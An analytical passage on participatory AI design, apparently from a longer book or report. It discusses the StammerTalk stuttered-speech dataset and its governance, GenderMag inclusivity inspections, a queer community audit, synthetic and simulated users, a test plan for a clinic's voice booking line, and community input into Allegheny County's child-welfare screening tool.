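The annotation rules were StammerTalk's equivalent of a prototype. Gong adapted them from existing rules for fluent speech, with advice from researchers, speech-language pathologists and other people who stutter. A Chinese company supplied annotators for free, but none of them stuttered or had worked with stuttered speech. They tried the rules on recordings three times, and each time Gong corrected their work, explained the corrections and revised the rules. He also checked the finished annotations and thought some were still unsatisfactory, but very good for work by people who don't stutter.

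Several people who stutter later developed the English guidelines together by comparing their annotations. StammerTalk's approach was quicker and probably more consistent, but it relied heavily on Gong's judgment.

An interface is easier to revise than a dataset. The researchers revised the chat page in *Touching or Chatting* with a blind co-author. A blind person can try a feature such as the page's spoken announcements with a screen reader and soon say whether it helps. By contrast, if StammerTalk's organisers had changed their minds about verbatim transcription after 50 hours of speech, they would have had to revise all the transcripts. But one blind co-author can't represent everyone who uses a screen reader, just as Gong can't represent everyone who stutters.

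### Error rates before and after fine-tuning

In *Learning from Real Stuttering*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten speech recognisers on StammerTalk's dataset, AS-70, and tested them on recordings kept out of training. Every model's character error rate fell by between 58% and 78%. The table gives three of the results, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Overall error rate | Stuttered passages transcribed exactly | Error rate outside those passages |
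|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 21.1% → 5.6% | 69.0% → 87.5% | 12.0% → 4.8% |
| Paraformer | 13.3% → 5.0% | 20.1% → 84.1% | 5.2% → 3.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 12.3% → 3.5% | 21.4% → 92.6% | 4.4% → 3.0% |

These are large improvements, but their value depends on what a person wants from the transcript. Qwen3-ASR already made few errors outside the stuttered passages, and most of its improvement came within them, probably because it learned to write out repetitions that it had previously removed. That would help someone who wants an exact record more than someone dictating a text message. Whisper large-v3 improved considerably in both kinds of passage, so its improvement should help more people.

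StammerTalk's choice of transcript therefore helped decide what counted as an improvement. The results are weaker evidence that people who stutter needed to run the project, because recordings from the university-led Speech Accessibility Project also reduced error rates sharply. StammerTalk's main advantage may have been trust, which helped a group with almost no money recruit 70 people. The university project has since joined with Wu's organisation to find speakers, according to its *project partnering with aimpower.org to recruit people who stutter* (2025).

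### Disagreements and the record of decisions

Gong wanted to release the recordings under a non-commercial licence. Wang was worried about privacy and the law, and wanted to publish only analyses and models based on them. The interviewers had edited out personal details, but a voice and a pattern of stuttering can still identify someone. The contributors had agreed to non-commercial sharing, so a release was permissible, though not necessarily wise.

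The outcome was closer to Gong's position, since other researchers can now use the recordings. It's hard to say who should have decided. StammerTalk has no formal membership, so even with a vote, it would have been unclear who could take part. The contributors had the most to lose from a leak, but the organisers had taken on legal risk. Data protection law is written on the assumption that a company or similar body controls personal data. StammerTalk was not a legal entity, so a few volunteers had to accept that role.

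A record of decisions can show whether participants changed anything. It should list each suggestion, what the project did about it, who decided and why. Li and Wu explain StammerTalk's main choices well, but they attribute the verbatim transcripts to Gong in one passage and to the community in another. Readers would need to know which is true to judge how widely StammerTalk shared power.

Smaller suggestions are easier to overlook. Sixteen contributors found the voice commands monotonous, and 11 wanted more time to talk with the interviewer. AImpower.org's English sessions still combine conversation with voice commands in a single hour. There may be a good reason for this, since people use voice commands, but contributors could judge that reason only if someone wrote it down.

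### Returning after launch

Gong and Wang stayed in touch with many contributors, and both co-authored *Our Collective Voices* (2025), which tested and fine-tuned speech recognisers on the dataset. After release, though, the main questions for contributors are who uses their recordings and for what.

In *Govern With, Not For*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people who stutter how they wanted others to handle recordings of their speech. They interviewed eight advocates, six of whom stutter, and then surveyed 83 people in China and 66 in the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much four conditions would matter to their willingness to share recordings.

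| Condition | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who has access | 4.30 | 4.27 |
| Regular updates on results | 4.48 | 3.59 |
| Anonymous data | 4.33 | 3.65 |
| Payment | 3.37 | 2.67 |

Knowing who has access mattered about equally in both countries. The other three conditions mattered more to the Chinese respondents. About 54% of them had "quite a few" or "many" negative thoughts about their stuttering, compared with 41% of the Americans. (Li and colleagues report 71% for China, but the counts in their chart work out to 54%.) Greater stigma could make a leak more harmful, which might explain why anonymity mattered more in China.

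Respondents in China and the United States preferred sharing data with universities and stuttering non-profits over sharing it with companies and the media. They strongly supported using recordings to improve technology, with average ratings of 4.52 in China and 4.32 in the United States. Support for commercial product development was 4.31 in China but 3.20 in the United States. Reluctance to share data with companies is a problem because they make the voice assistants that most people use. A non-profit could hold the recordings and set conditions for companies, but it would need money and lawyers to enforce them.

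The advocates' experiences show how much work this involves. One, who helps run a database of disfluent speech, refused a request to use recordings in an art installation because contributors hadn't agreed to that. She also deleted one contributor's recordings when that person asked years later. Another advocate, short of time, put together a release form mostly with ChatGPT and only later realised that a technology company might want the recordings. Organisers of the Chinese dataset said it took nearly a year and considerable legal help to share it with researchers outside China.

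The survey is more useful for listing people's concerns than for ranking them. People rated each safeguard separately and didn't have to choose between them, so most safeguards scored highly. A volunteer group that can't afford regular updates, checks on every user and a deletion service together would still have to guess which one people would give up. Li and colleagues also recruited through stuttering organisations, whose members may be more willing than others to share recordings and to do so for little money.

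Researchers can also find new uses for recordings after contributors have given consent. In their 2026 study, Lu and colleagues trained speech generators on AS-70 to produce artificial stuttered speech. Adding this speech to the training data reduced Qwen3-ASR's error rate further, from 3.5% to 3.2%. The extra data may help people who stutter, but contributors who talked to Gong or Wang in 2023 may not have expected their recordings to be used to generate stuttered speech. Of the three risks in the governance survey, respondents in both countries were most worried about harmful AI-generated content.

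Lu and colleagues followed the dataset's licence and warn against using the generated speech to impersonate anyone without consent. Telling contributors about the project and asking whether they object would go further, and come closer to the regular updates many respondents wanted. This would work best before training begins, because deleting a recording later does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and the organisers would also have to ask every team with a copy to delete it.

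## Testing with the people a system is meant to serve

Even when many people share in a system's design decisions, the system still needs testing, because those people can't foresee everything that will go wrong for others. Inclusive testing takes three main forms, which differ mostly in who judges the system.

| Kind of test | Who judges | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
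| Structured inspection | The product team, answering set questions | Confusing steps, before anyone has used the product | Whatever the team doesn't know about its users |
| Usability sessions | End-users, by attempting tasks | Barriers and workarounds that nobody predicted | Rare faults, and errors that users can't notice |
| Community audit | People from an affected group, who decide what counts as harm | Objectionable goals, categories and terms of use | How often each harm happens |

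Inspection usually takes the least effort, because a team can inspect a sketch in an afternoon. Usability sessions require recruits and a product that at least partly works. A community audit also requires recruits, but it can happen before a product exists, since people can object to an idea.

### Inspecting a product with GenderMag

GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) is a structured inspection for finding inclusivity bugs. It is based on five ways people differ when they solve problems with software, and it gives each of three personas, or invented users, a set of these traits.

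| Problem-solving style | Abi | Pat | Tim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Avoids it | Avoids it | Tolerates it |
| Confidence with computers, compared with peers | Lower | Medium | Higher |
| Motivation | Getting a task done | Getting a task done | Enjoying the technology |
| Processing information | Comprehensive | Comprehensive | Selective |
| Learning | Follows a process | Tinkers and reflects | Tinkers, sometimes to excess |

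The team picks a persona and a goal, then divides the goal into subgoals and actions. It asks these questions as it goes, answering yes, no or maybe and giving a reason.

1. Will Abi have formed this subgoal as a step towards the overall goal?
2. Will Abi take this action at this step?
3. If Abi does the right thing, will Abi know that and see some progress?

A "no" or "maybe" is an inclusivity bug if the team can trace it to one of Abi's styles. On average, women lean towards Abi's styles and men towards Tim's, so a bug that affects Abi will probably affect more women than men.

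A product that suits both Abi and Tim won't necessarily suit everyone between them, although in theory it should. It could offer a slow guided route for Abi and an open workspace for Tim, and still frustrate Pat, who avoids risk but likes to tinker.

### What three AI teams found

Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, studied three teams as they used GenderMag on their own AI products. Team Game was explaining how an AI player chooses its moves in a board game similar to noughts and crosses. Team Weather had a tool, already used across one US state, that predicts when cold will damage wine grapes. Team Farm was designing a dashboard to tell grape growers when to irrigate. All three teams chose the persona Abi. Over eight sessions, they found 83 instances of six types of bug and fixed 47.

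| What Abi might ask | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What does this even mean? | 27 | 14 |
| Why even look at this? | 19 | 10 |
| What should I do? | 12 | 8 |
| What does this input have to do with that output? | 9 | 7 |
| Where is the rest of the information? | 9 | 4 |
| What has changed? | 7 | 4 |

Team Farm's dashboard had graphs of soil readings. The team decided that Abi wouldn't know the graphs could help with irrigation, and so wouldn't risk spending time on them. It added a blue rectangle that growers could point at to see when and how much to irrigate. In a later inspection, the team concluded that Abi wouldn't understand the rectangle either, and replaced it with a picture of a tap and a water drop.

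Team Game's chart ranked all 36 squares on the board from the AI's best move to its worst, but Abi couldn't tell which mark belonged to which square. The team linked each mark to its square, so that highlighting one also highlighted the other.

None of the teams had noticed these types of bug before the study. One or two researchers joined each inspection and contributed to the evaluation, so teams working alone might find fewer bugs. The researchers only watched while the teams designed the fixes.

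During the first five sessions, no team considered that Abi might not believe the AI. Team Game then pointed out that ordinary software fails because of the user or the interface, but an AI product can also fail because the AI is wrong. The researchers tried asking the question about progress twice, once for an Abi who believes the AI and once for an Abi who doubts it. Team Farm found this confusing and went back to the original question. Asking the question about the next action twice worked better. Team Weather did this and discovered that a grower who doubted a frost prediction had nothing to do next in the interface. One team member said the design assumed that the user would believe the AI.

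That was an important discovery, especially for users who can't easily check an AI's output. The new version's advantage is that it makes a team think about doubt at all, but there is less evidence that it is better overall. It turned up 17 bugs in two sessions, slightly fewer per session than the original, which turned up 54 in five.

### Personas are not users

The 83 bugs are predictions about an invented person. Only Team Game's fixes were tested with real people. None of the 69 participants had formal training in AI. Half used the original game and half used the revised one. Those who used the revised game understood the AI's reasoning significantly better, and women's and men's scores were closer, but they were not significantly better at predicting the AI's next move. Because the revised game included all the fixes at once, the experiment can't show which ones helped or how many of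 the predicted bugs were false alarms.

All three teams skipped the Tim persona to save time. Many of their fixes added labels, legends and hints, which might annoy someone like Tim, who processes information selectively. But in Team Game's experiment, participants with Tim's styles also understood the revised version better.

A bigger gap is that the five styles don't cover speech, sight or hearing. A voice assistant could pass a GenderMag inspection and still cut off everyone who blocks on a word. A team could invent a persona who stutters, but it would have to guess how that person behaves, and inclusive testing is supposed to catch wrong guesses of this kind.

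Critics also object that personas stereotype. A persona called Abigail who lacks confidence with computers could encourage a team to see women that way. GenderMag partly avoids this by fixing only the persona's problem-solving styles. Abi is short for Abigail or Abishek, and teams choose the persona's age, job and pronouns. Team Farm's Abi was a 49-year-old farm manager who used "he". This approach fits a growing preference among designers for personas built on behaviour instead of demographics, according to Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. But the method's claim to find gender bugs still depends on averages, and a team can wrongly treat those averages as rules by concluding, for example, that "women won't click this".

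### An audit by queer participants

Unlike GenderMag's questions, a community audit lets people challenge the product's purpose. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop in which 16 queer people examined four kinds of AI system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that targets adverts using what people tell it, a filter that removes "sexually explicit" images, and the labelling of hateful posts to train filters.

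Each group of four had 30 minutes to list harms on a worksheet under four headings: content (what the system produces or removes), conduct (the behaviour it enables), contact (the connections it makes or breaks) and contract (the terms on which people use it or work on it). The headings came from research on risks to children online. The worksheet also covered each stage of development, with questions such as "Whose data is included?"

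The groups raised issues that an accuracy score would not reveal. The group with the image filter asked who had defined "sexually explicit", because a definition can treat drag performers as indecent before training begins. Another group worried that someone who told the free chatbot about a gambling problem would see casino adverts. The therapy group feared that transcripts from real therapists would carry over a history of treating queer identities as illness. It also recognised that the chatbot might be worth its risks for someone who could not safely see a therapist.

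All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. This agreement is weak evidence about where harms begin. The groups had no actual product to examine, so they could reason about its purpose and data more easily than about its behaviour. They also shared a worksheet, which Pranav and colleagues concede may have steered them to similar answers. Some of the harms were also in the instructions, where the description of the image filter already mentioned disparities affecting queer creators.

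The paper's abstract describes harms that standard technical audits "cannot detect", but the researchers did not compare their audit with a non-participatory one. They acknowledge in the limitations section that they therefore "cannot empirically demonstrate" that theirs found anything a technical audit would miss, and they present it as a proof of concept. The participants all had technical backgrounds in AI and came from a single conference, so a technical team might have produced much the same list. A fair comparison would give a community group and a technical team the same real product and equal time, then ask other people to verify each harm they reported.

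### Stutters made by software

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate the speech they lack. *FluentNet* (2020) introduced LibriStutter, a set of 20 hours of fluent audiobook recordings with 15,000 artificial stutters added. To make a sound repetition, software copies the start of a word up to three times and adds short pauses. To make a prolongation, it stretches the last fifth of a word to five times its length.

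That is an odd choice, since people who stutter usually prolong sounds near the start of a word. LibriStutter also has no silent blocks, so it is a poor test for cut-offs. A speech-language pathologist advised the project, but the paper describes realism as "not a focus".

In *Lost in Transcription*, Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) produced a more varied set, with pauses of one to three seconds between or inside words. They measured the word error rates of six speech recognisers on this set and on real recordings of people who stutter.

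| Recogniser | Real stutters | Synthetic stutters |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 12.1% | 19.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| RevAI | 26.3% | 25.4% |
| Google Cloud | 27.5% | 26.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 38.0% | 25.9% |
| IBM Watson | 47.6% | 56.0% |
| Average | 28.1% | 29.5% |

The averages are close, but the synthetic test would mislead anyone choosing between Google's service and wav2vec. It puts wav2vec slightly ahead, although wav2vec makes far more errors than Google's service on real stutters. One likely reason is that wav2vec had trained on audiobooks from the same collection used in the synthetic test. Part of the difference therefore comes from the type of recording (audiobooks versus interviews and read passages) rather than the stutters.

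Mujtaba and colleagues warn against studying bias with their synthetic data alone, or training on it, but the speech that Lu and colleagues generated from StammerTalk's recordings worked well for training. Fine-tuning Whisper large-v3 on only the generated speech lowered the character error rate to between 6.1% and 6.7%, nearly as low as with the real recordings. A smaller Whisper model had a lower error rate when generated speech was added to the real recordings (7.7%) than when the real recordings were used twice (8.8%). Synthetic speech can therefore add to what contributors have recorded, but the researchers still needed real recordings to test whether it worked.

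### Language models in the role of users

Companies now sell simulated participants, which are language models prompted to answer as a particular kind of person. Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four models and 3,200 people. For groups such as women, Black people and people with impaired vision, they collected answers from members, from outsiders imitating members, and from models prompted to answer as members.

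When Wang and colleagues asked language models what it is like to be someone with impaired vision in American society, the answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision wrote themselves in 18 of 24 comparisons. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues think this happens because people rarely state their own identity when they write, so text that names a group often comes from outside it. Some of the mismatch may also have arisen because the models imagined someone blind, while many of the respondents, who included colour-blind people, were not.

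The models' answers were also much less varied than people's. Raising the setting that controls randomness made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

These models date from 2023, but newer ones have similar problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared answers from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with people's real answers to two large surveys. It also compared the models with a simple lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the best model only matched the table, at about 59% correct. On values across 63 countries, the table was right 39% of the time, while models asked for a single answer were right 17% to 25% of the time.

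The models also exaggerated how much a person's group determines their opinions. The researchers measured this as

η² = B / (B + W)

where B is the variation in answers between groups and W is the variation within them. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in a model's answers. Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of the worry that models flatten groups. The two findings fit together, though, because making everyone in a group sound alike shrinks W. If B is 1 and W is 9, η² is 10%. Cut W to 1 and it rises to 50%, although the groups are no further apart. The models did push groups further apart as well, inflating the gaps between them two- to fourfold.

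Neither survey test involved disability, so applying the results to simulated users who are blind or stutter requires some extrapolation. But a product team has good reason to expect that simulated blind users will constantly bring up blindness and all want the same thing.

There is still a reasonable case for simulation. Chen and colleagues found that models reproduced the overall spread of a population's answers fairly well when asked for percentages. Wang and colleagues accept simulated participants for pilot studies, or where the material would distress real people. They also found that personas based on hobbies or personality did at least as well as demographic ones when the aim is only to collect a wider range of reactions. *UXAgent* (2025), which presents software agents that try out websites, cites a simulation of 1,052 people that predicted their survey answers with 85% accuracy.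 That simulation drew on long interviews with the same people, so researchers still had to recruit them. According to *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), researchers must establish validity separately for each use.

Simulation seems most useful when it operates the product instead of imitating a person's opinions. *ScreenAudit* (2025) describes a tool that runs a screen reader on an app and has a language model examine the result, rather than asking the model to guess how the app will behave. *VIP-Sim* (2025) lets designers look through a simulation of 21 symptoms, such as blurred vision. Seven people with visual impairments helped develop it, but the paper still tells designers to consult visually impaired people directly. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) lets designers experiment with how their assumptions about neurodivergent users affect a task, but rules out using the tool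 as a substitute for those users' participation.

A team can use any of these tools to find faults, since it can check each fault afterwards, but it shouldn't use them to clear a product for release. If a simulated user has no trouble, the product may be fine, or the simulation may have left out a problem that real users would have.

### A test plan for an appointment line

Suppose a clinic wants patients to book, move and cancel appointments by talking to software over the phone. The numbers in this plan are judgments, and another clinic could reasonably choose different ones.

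Before anyone builds the phone line, the clinic should ask patients who find phone calls difficult whether they want it, what should happen to their recordings and what must stay available. Some might prefer online booking. The team then reviews a draft script from the perspectives of both Abi and Tim, including what callers can do if they doubt the date the line reads back. The team can also play recordings to the line, with added pauses of one to five seconds, to find out when the line interrupts.

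**Whom to recruit.** The release test needs 30 people in each of four groups:

- people who stutter, including at least 10 with severe stutters and 10 with frequent blocks
- people with dysarthria or aphasia
- people with accents that are common among the clinic's patients but rare in speech benchmarks
- a comparison group of other patients

Recruiting only through support groups would miss people who hide their stutter, so the clinic should also write to its own patients. It should pay all participants and let them sign up without phoning. Receptionists should review the script, because they know how callers ask for things. Some deaf patients call through captioned phones or relay services, so a few of them should test the line too.

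Another eight people from each group take part in usability sessions first, while the team can still make changes. If a fault affects a quarter of a group, the chance that at least one of the eight will run into it is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. The release test needs new callers, because those from the usability sessions will have learned how the line works.

**Which tasks.** Callers use their own phones and their own words to do the following:

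1. Give their name and date of birth, and book an appointment. Callers who stutter can't swap their own name for an easier word.
2. Move the appointment, when the line has deliberately read back the wrong day.
3. Ask for a receptionist.
4. Report an urgent symptom, such as chest pain, from a card.

The team decides whether the line is ready for release by checking its bookings against the clinic's calendar. They use word error rate only to help explain failures.

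| Measure | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|
| Urgent symptom reaches a person | One call that doesn't |
| Caller reaches a receptionist on request | One caller who can't |
| Wrong booking that the caller didn't notice | One, until the team has found and fixed the cause |
| Right appointment booked on the first call, without help | Any group with at least three fewer successes than the comparison group |
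| Line interrupts a caller who hasn't finished | More than 5% of any group's turns |

The three-person rule will sometimes block a good product. If 90% of callers in every group could really book an appointment, chance alone would produce a gap large enough to trigger the rule about 14% of the time for each group. But if only 70% of people who stutter could book, the test would detect the problem about 88% of the time. Checking a false alarm takes the clinic a few weeks and another round of calls, while a missed fault could leave patients unable to get an appointment.

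Even if all 30 people who stutter reach a receptionist in the test, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, so the clinic should keep a number that a person answers. Before the first test call, it should also decide which failures will block the launch. Callers from the recruited groups should have a vote on any exception. Otherwise a manager with a launch date to meet could decide that one failed call doesn't count.

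## When participation changes the product and when it does not

Training on recordings from StammerTalk or the university-led Speech Accessibility Project made speech recognisers much more accurate. These results don't show whether letting the people recorded make decisions also helps.

### Separating data from decisions

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary them independently. Suppose several teams each build a voice assistant, and half of the teams receive new recordings of people who stutter. In some teams, people who stutter decide how to label the speech, how long the assistant waits and which faults should block a launch. In the others, engineers make those decisions. The table gives invented success rates for commands from speakers who stutter.

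| | Engineers decide | People who stutter decide |
|---|---|---|
| No new recordings | 60% | 64% |
| New recordings | 80% | 86% |

Of the 26-point gain from 60% to 86%, the recordings alone account for 20 points and the decisions add 6. Someone who compared only the 60% with the 86% could easily credit the whole gain to participation. The decisions also help a little without new recordings, perhaps because people who stutter chose a longer wait.

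This experiment would be very expensive because it compares teams. Recruiting more users would make each team's result more precise but would not show how another team would have done. If teams' results had a standard deviation of 6 points, the formula for the number of speakers in an accent test would give about 16 teams on each side of the comparison (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 16). That would mean paying 32 teams to build versions of the same assistant, which few funders would do.

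A cheaper experiment could isolate one decision, whether to transcribe stuttered speech verbatim. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on StammerTalk's verbatim transcripts and another on versions edited to show only what the speakers intended to say. People who stutter and had no part in the project would then use both copies without knowing which was which. The recordings, model and budget would be the same. The users would have to judge the results, since word error rate depends on which kind of transcript counts as correct. This experiment would not test some of the most important decisions, such as whether to build the product at all.

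Research on ordinary software gives some support for involving users. In a 2015 systematic review, Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi examined 87 studies published between 1980 and 2012. User involvement contributed to system success in 52, had a negative effect in 12, and had an unclear effect in 23. These counts don't show how large the benefit was. Good funding or management may also make a project more likely both to involve users and to succeed, which could explain some of the 52 positive results.

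The GenderMag experiment was better controlled, but the team had revised its game for an imagined user. The result is therefore better evidence for careful inspection than for sharing decisions with users.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, held public meetings about its child-welfare software and paid for several evaluations, but the families it affects seem to have had little influence on the main decisions. The county's Department of Human Services began using the software, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. Call screeners and their supervisors use it to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate.

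The tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, according to a research review by Allegheny County DHS (2024). It produces a score from 1 to 20 using county records, including those on jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care (Allegheny County DHS, *Frequently-Asked Questions*, 2019). If the score is 18 or more and the household has a child under 16, the default is to investigate, though a supervisor can override it.

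The county dates the start of the process to 2014, when it asked for proposals to "design and implement" decision-support tools and predictive analytics. It received 15 proposals and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. By the time it made the request, the county had already decided that it wanted software to make predictions from its data. Parents could still have influenced which records the tool used, but they could not easily have influenced whether the county should make predictions at all.

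The county then held six meetings about the project, first three for "key external stakeholders and funders" and then three open to the community. It invited more than 30 groups to the community meetings, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. The county says feedback from the community meetings influenced the project throughout, but doesn't name any change that resulted.

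*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) analysed 22 documents about public-sector AI, eight of them from Allegheny County. It found that the outside stakeholders in the county's process evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena write that no document in their collection shows families taking part. The evaluation does record a question from the community meetings about whether the tool would collect new data on families. Presenters answered that it used only data the county already held.

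In separate research, affected families had objected to treating poverty as a sign of child maltreatment. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered this objection as a criticism of the design. They blame what they call a "legibility trap", in which an agency decides how to record participation before anyone speaks, for example by counting meetings and listing concerns about data. Officials can easily record a question about privacy this way, but a demand to scrap the software doesn't fit the agency's categories and tends to be left out of the official account.

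The argument is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than Pandey and Saxena suggest. They quote the county's account of the six meetings but stop just before the three open ones. Parents may not have come to those meetings, but omitting them makes the process look more closed than it was.

Officials did record the objections, but eight years after the launch and mainly as a problem of public perception. The county's 2024 review, which seems to be one of the 22 documents, describes a study in which parents, lawyers and social workers discussed such tools. It lists their complaints about surveillance and racism, their view that the money would do more good if families received it, and their wish for families to have more say. The county comments that the concerns "did not appear justified".

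Some of the tool's developers had heard from families earlier. Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a colleague on the design team, co-wrote the 2019 research that Pandey and Saxena cite for the challenge about poverty. By then the tool had been in use for nearly three years. An analysis of documents can't show what the developers thought of the criticism, or whether someone changed an official's mind at a meeting and no one recorded it.

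In late 2018 the county revised the tool so that it no longer predicted whether someone would report a family again, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse. The county also credits frontline staff with changes to its policies. These changes came from evaluations, data and employees, and the published accounts don't credit any of them to parents.

### Better results without the families' agreement

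Even so, the tool may have reduced racial disparities. In one study the county cites, the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children in the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the launch. The researchers adjusted for changes in reports that the tool didn't affect, which makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, although the county is summarising research on its own software.

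Pandey and Saxena reply that the screeners deserve the credit. They cite a study in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates, but workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Both findings can be true. One compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and the other compares workers' decisions with the results of always following the tool's score. Screeners using the tool could do better than screeners without it or the tool alone.

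A software fault is further evidence that the screeners' judgment mattered. During the first year, the tool displayed some scores wrongly, and the screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The screeners knew details of the allegations that weren't available to the tool, and apparently used them. Yet in later interviews, some screeners felt that the county discounted their feedback, and one asked a researcher to explain how the tool worked. The screeners' knowledge improved decisions when they used the tool, which suggests that this knowledge would also have been useful in designing it, though nobody tested that.

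These results don't measure what the families objected to. The tool learns from past removals, which are court decisions about families, much as the antibiotic orders in the first sepsis model were doctors' decisions. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm". Removal and harm are different, as a parent whose child was removed because of poor housing could have pointed out.

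The county has answers to the charge that the tool merely detects poverty. Judges decide on removals after hearing from lawyers for every side, so that outcome is fairly independent of county staff. Children with the highest score were about 21 times as likely as those with the lowest to have a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide. For 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score. These answers are reasonable, but they don't settle whether it is fair to use a family's benefit or mental health records against it, and families could reject that use even if the predictions were accurate.

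### Where participation happens

Allegheny is only one case, and critics chose it partly because it is well documented. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collects records of 131 participatory AI projects, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian work. This table shows the stages at which people took part. One project can appear in several rows.

| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
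| Framing the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Participation is much rarer in building models than in deciding what they are for or overseeing them. This may be sensible, since most people have little to say about a training algorithm. But choices that look technical can matter a great deal to users, such as how long a voice assistant waits before responding. If participants help only to frame the problem and evaluate the result, engineers will make those choices without them.

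The map is more encouraging than the earlier survey of 80 papers, which found mostly consultation. Mushkani classed 39 projects as community-led and 26 as co-design, but only 6 as public consultation. Much of this difference is probably because Mushkani left out projects that tested a product with users but gave them no influence over decisions. For the same reason, the map can't show how common real influence is. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and about half the projects are in North America or Europe.

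Mushkani coded the participants, methods and stages for every project, but describes no field for whether the system worked better or the participants were better off. A researcher therefore couldn't use the map to test whether community-led projects produce better software than consultations do. It is also hard to find out which projects lasted, because only 29 records give an end year, though this is partly since 79 projects are still active.

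### Objections and replies

Tokenism is the most common complaint about participation. Sharvari Bondre, in an overview for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, writes that developers often ask communities to comment on options after making the main decisions. In one of Bondre's examples, a Danish job-placement project, data scientists set out to build algorithms that profile individuals, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation. A workshop on improving the profiles could not have fixed the problem the caseworkers saw. Tokenism is a better reason to share more power than to stop consulting people. Developers can at least say before the first session which decisions are still open, so that people can decline to take part if none are.

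Companies can also use participation to get cheap labour. Bondre writes that they sometimes describe data labelling and content moderation as community engagement, although the workers are often badly paid and decide nothing. Partnership on AI warns that marginalised communities have long been asked to give their time for free. Paying participants solves only part of the problem. A well-paid annotator who follows someone else's guidelines still has no say in what counts as correct, and an advocacy group that depends on a company's money may find it harder to criticise the company's product.

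Participants are often unusual. Bondre notes that educated, tech-savvy volunteers tend to dominate, as they did in the queer community audit. How much this matters depends on what the developers want to learn. If one blind tester can't find the "Send" button, the fault is real however unusual the tester is. But a few testers can't show what most blind people prefer, so developers need a survey for that. Participants who make binding decisions for others should also have some mandate from them, for example through an election.

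Members of a group may disagree so strongly that no one can speak for it. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) interviewed the project leads of three disability organisations, including one for people with dwarfism, for *Terms of Care*. When that organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter, members filed complaints against one another. The organisation put some people on probation and stopped selling one company's accessibility products. Its board decides major questions by majority vote, but members from long-established families have extra influence, and places on its conference committee depend on "who knows who".

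A company that consults this board will therefore hear some members more clearly than others. But if it left the organisation out, the disagreement would remain and engineers would settle the question, probably without knowing that anyone disagreed. In some products people don't have to agree, because each user can choose a setting.

Delay and cost are a more practical worry. Partnership on AI acknowledges that small teams with tight deadlines and budgets can easily put off involving people. In Allegheny, though, money was probably not the main obstacle. The county lists $1,185,424 in costs for developing the tool, including about a third for evaluations and none for community participation. Paying 20 parents $50 an hour for 40 hours each would have added $40,000, or about 3%.

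The delay caused by participation can do more harm than the expense. Before the county adopted the tool, screeners dismissed one in four of the reports that the model rated as highest risk. If the tool helps to protect children, postponing it for a year of meetings would have left some children in danger. But the county spent two years developing it, and could have worked with parents during that time.

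General-purpose models raise a harder problem because their developers can't list everyone who will use them or be affected by them. Bondre, drawing on work by Harini Suresh and others, doubts that affected communities can meaningfully shape a model designed for every purpose. Communities could instead help adapt the model for a particular use, such as a clinic's phone line, but the adapted version may still have the original's faults.

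Developers can test for many faults without a list of users. The maker of a speech recogniser can't predict which hospitals will use it, but can predict that some speakers will pause, repeat sounds or speak very quietly. People who speak in these ways could help to write tests for every new version. Whoever adapts the model could then involve local end-users in decisions that depend on the setting. The company would still control the original model, and Bondre points out that such companies currently have little incentive to share control.

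### Payment and published responses

Paying participants and publicly responding to their suggestions are fairly easy reforms, because the developer keeps the final say. Payment mainly affects who can afford to take part. A published response lets outsiders judge whether the developer had a good reason for rejecting a suggestion.

Allegheny already publishes some responses. It answered its ethical reviewers, and in January 2018 it posted a reply to the author Virginia Eubanks, saying that her account of the tool contained "numerous inaccuracies". These replies are useful, but a parent who speaks at a meeting is less likely to get one than a published author. Pandey and Saxena propose that agencies also publish dissenting testimony and demands not to deploy a system. That would make it much harder for an agency to count a hostile meeting as successful engagement.

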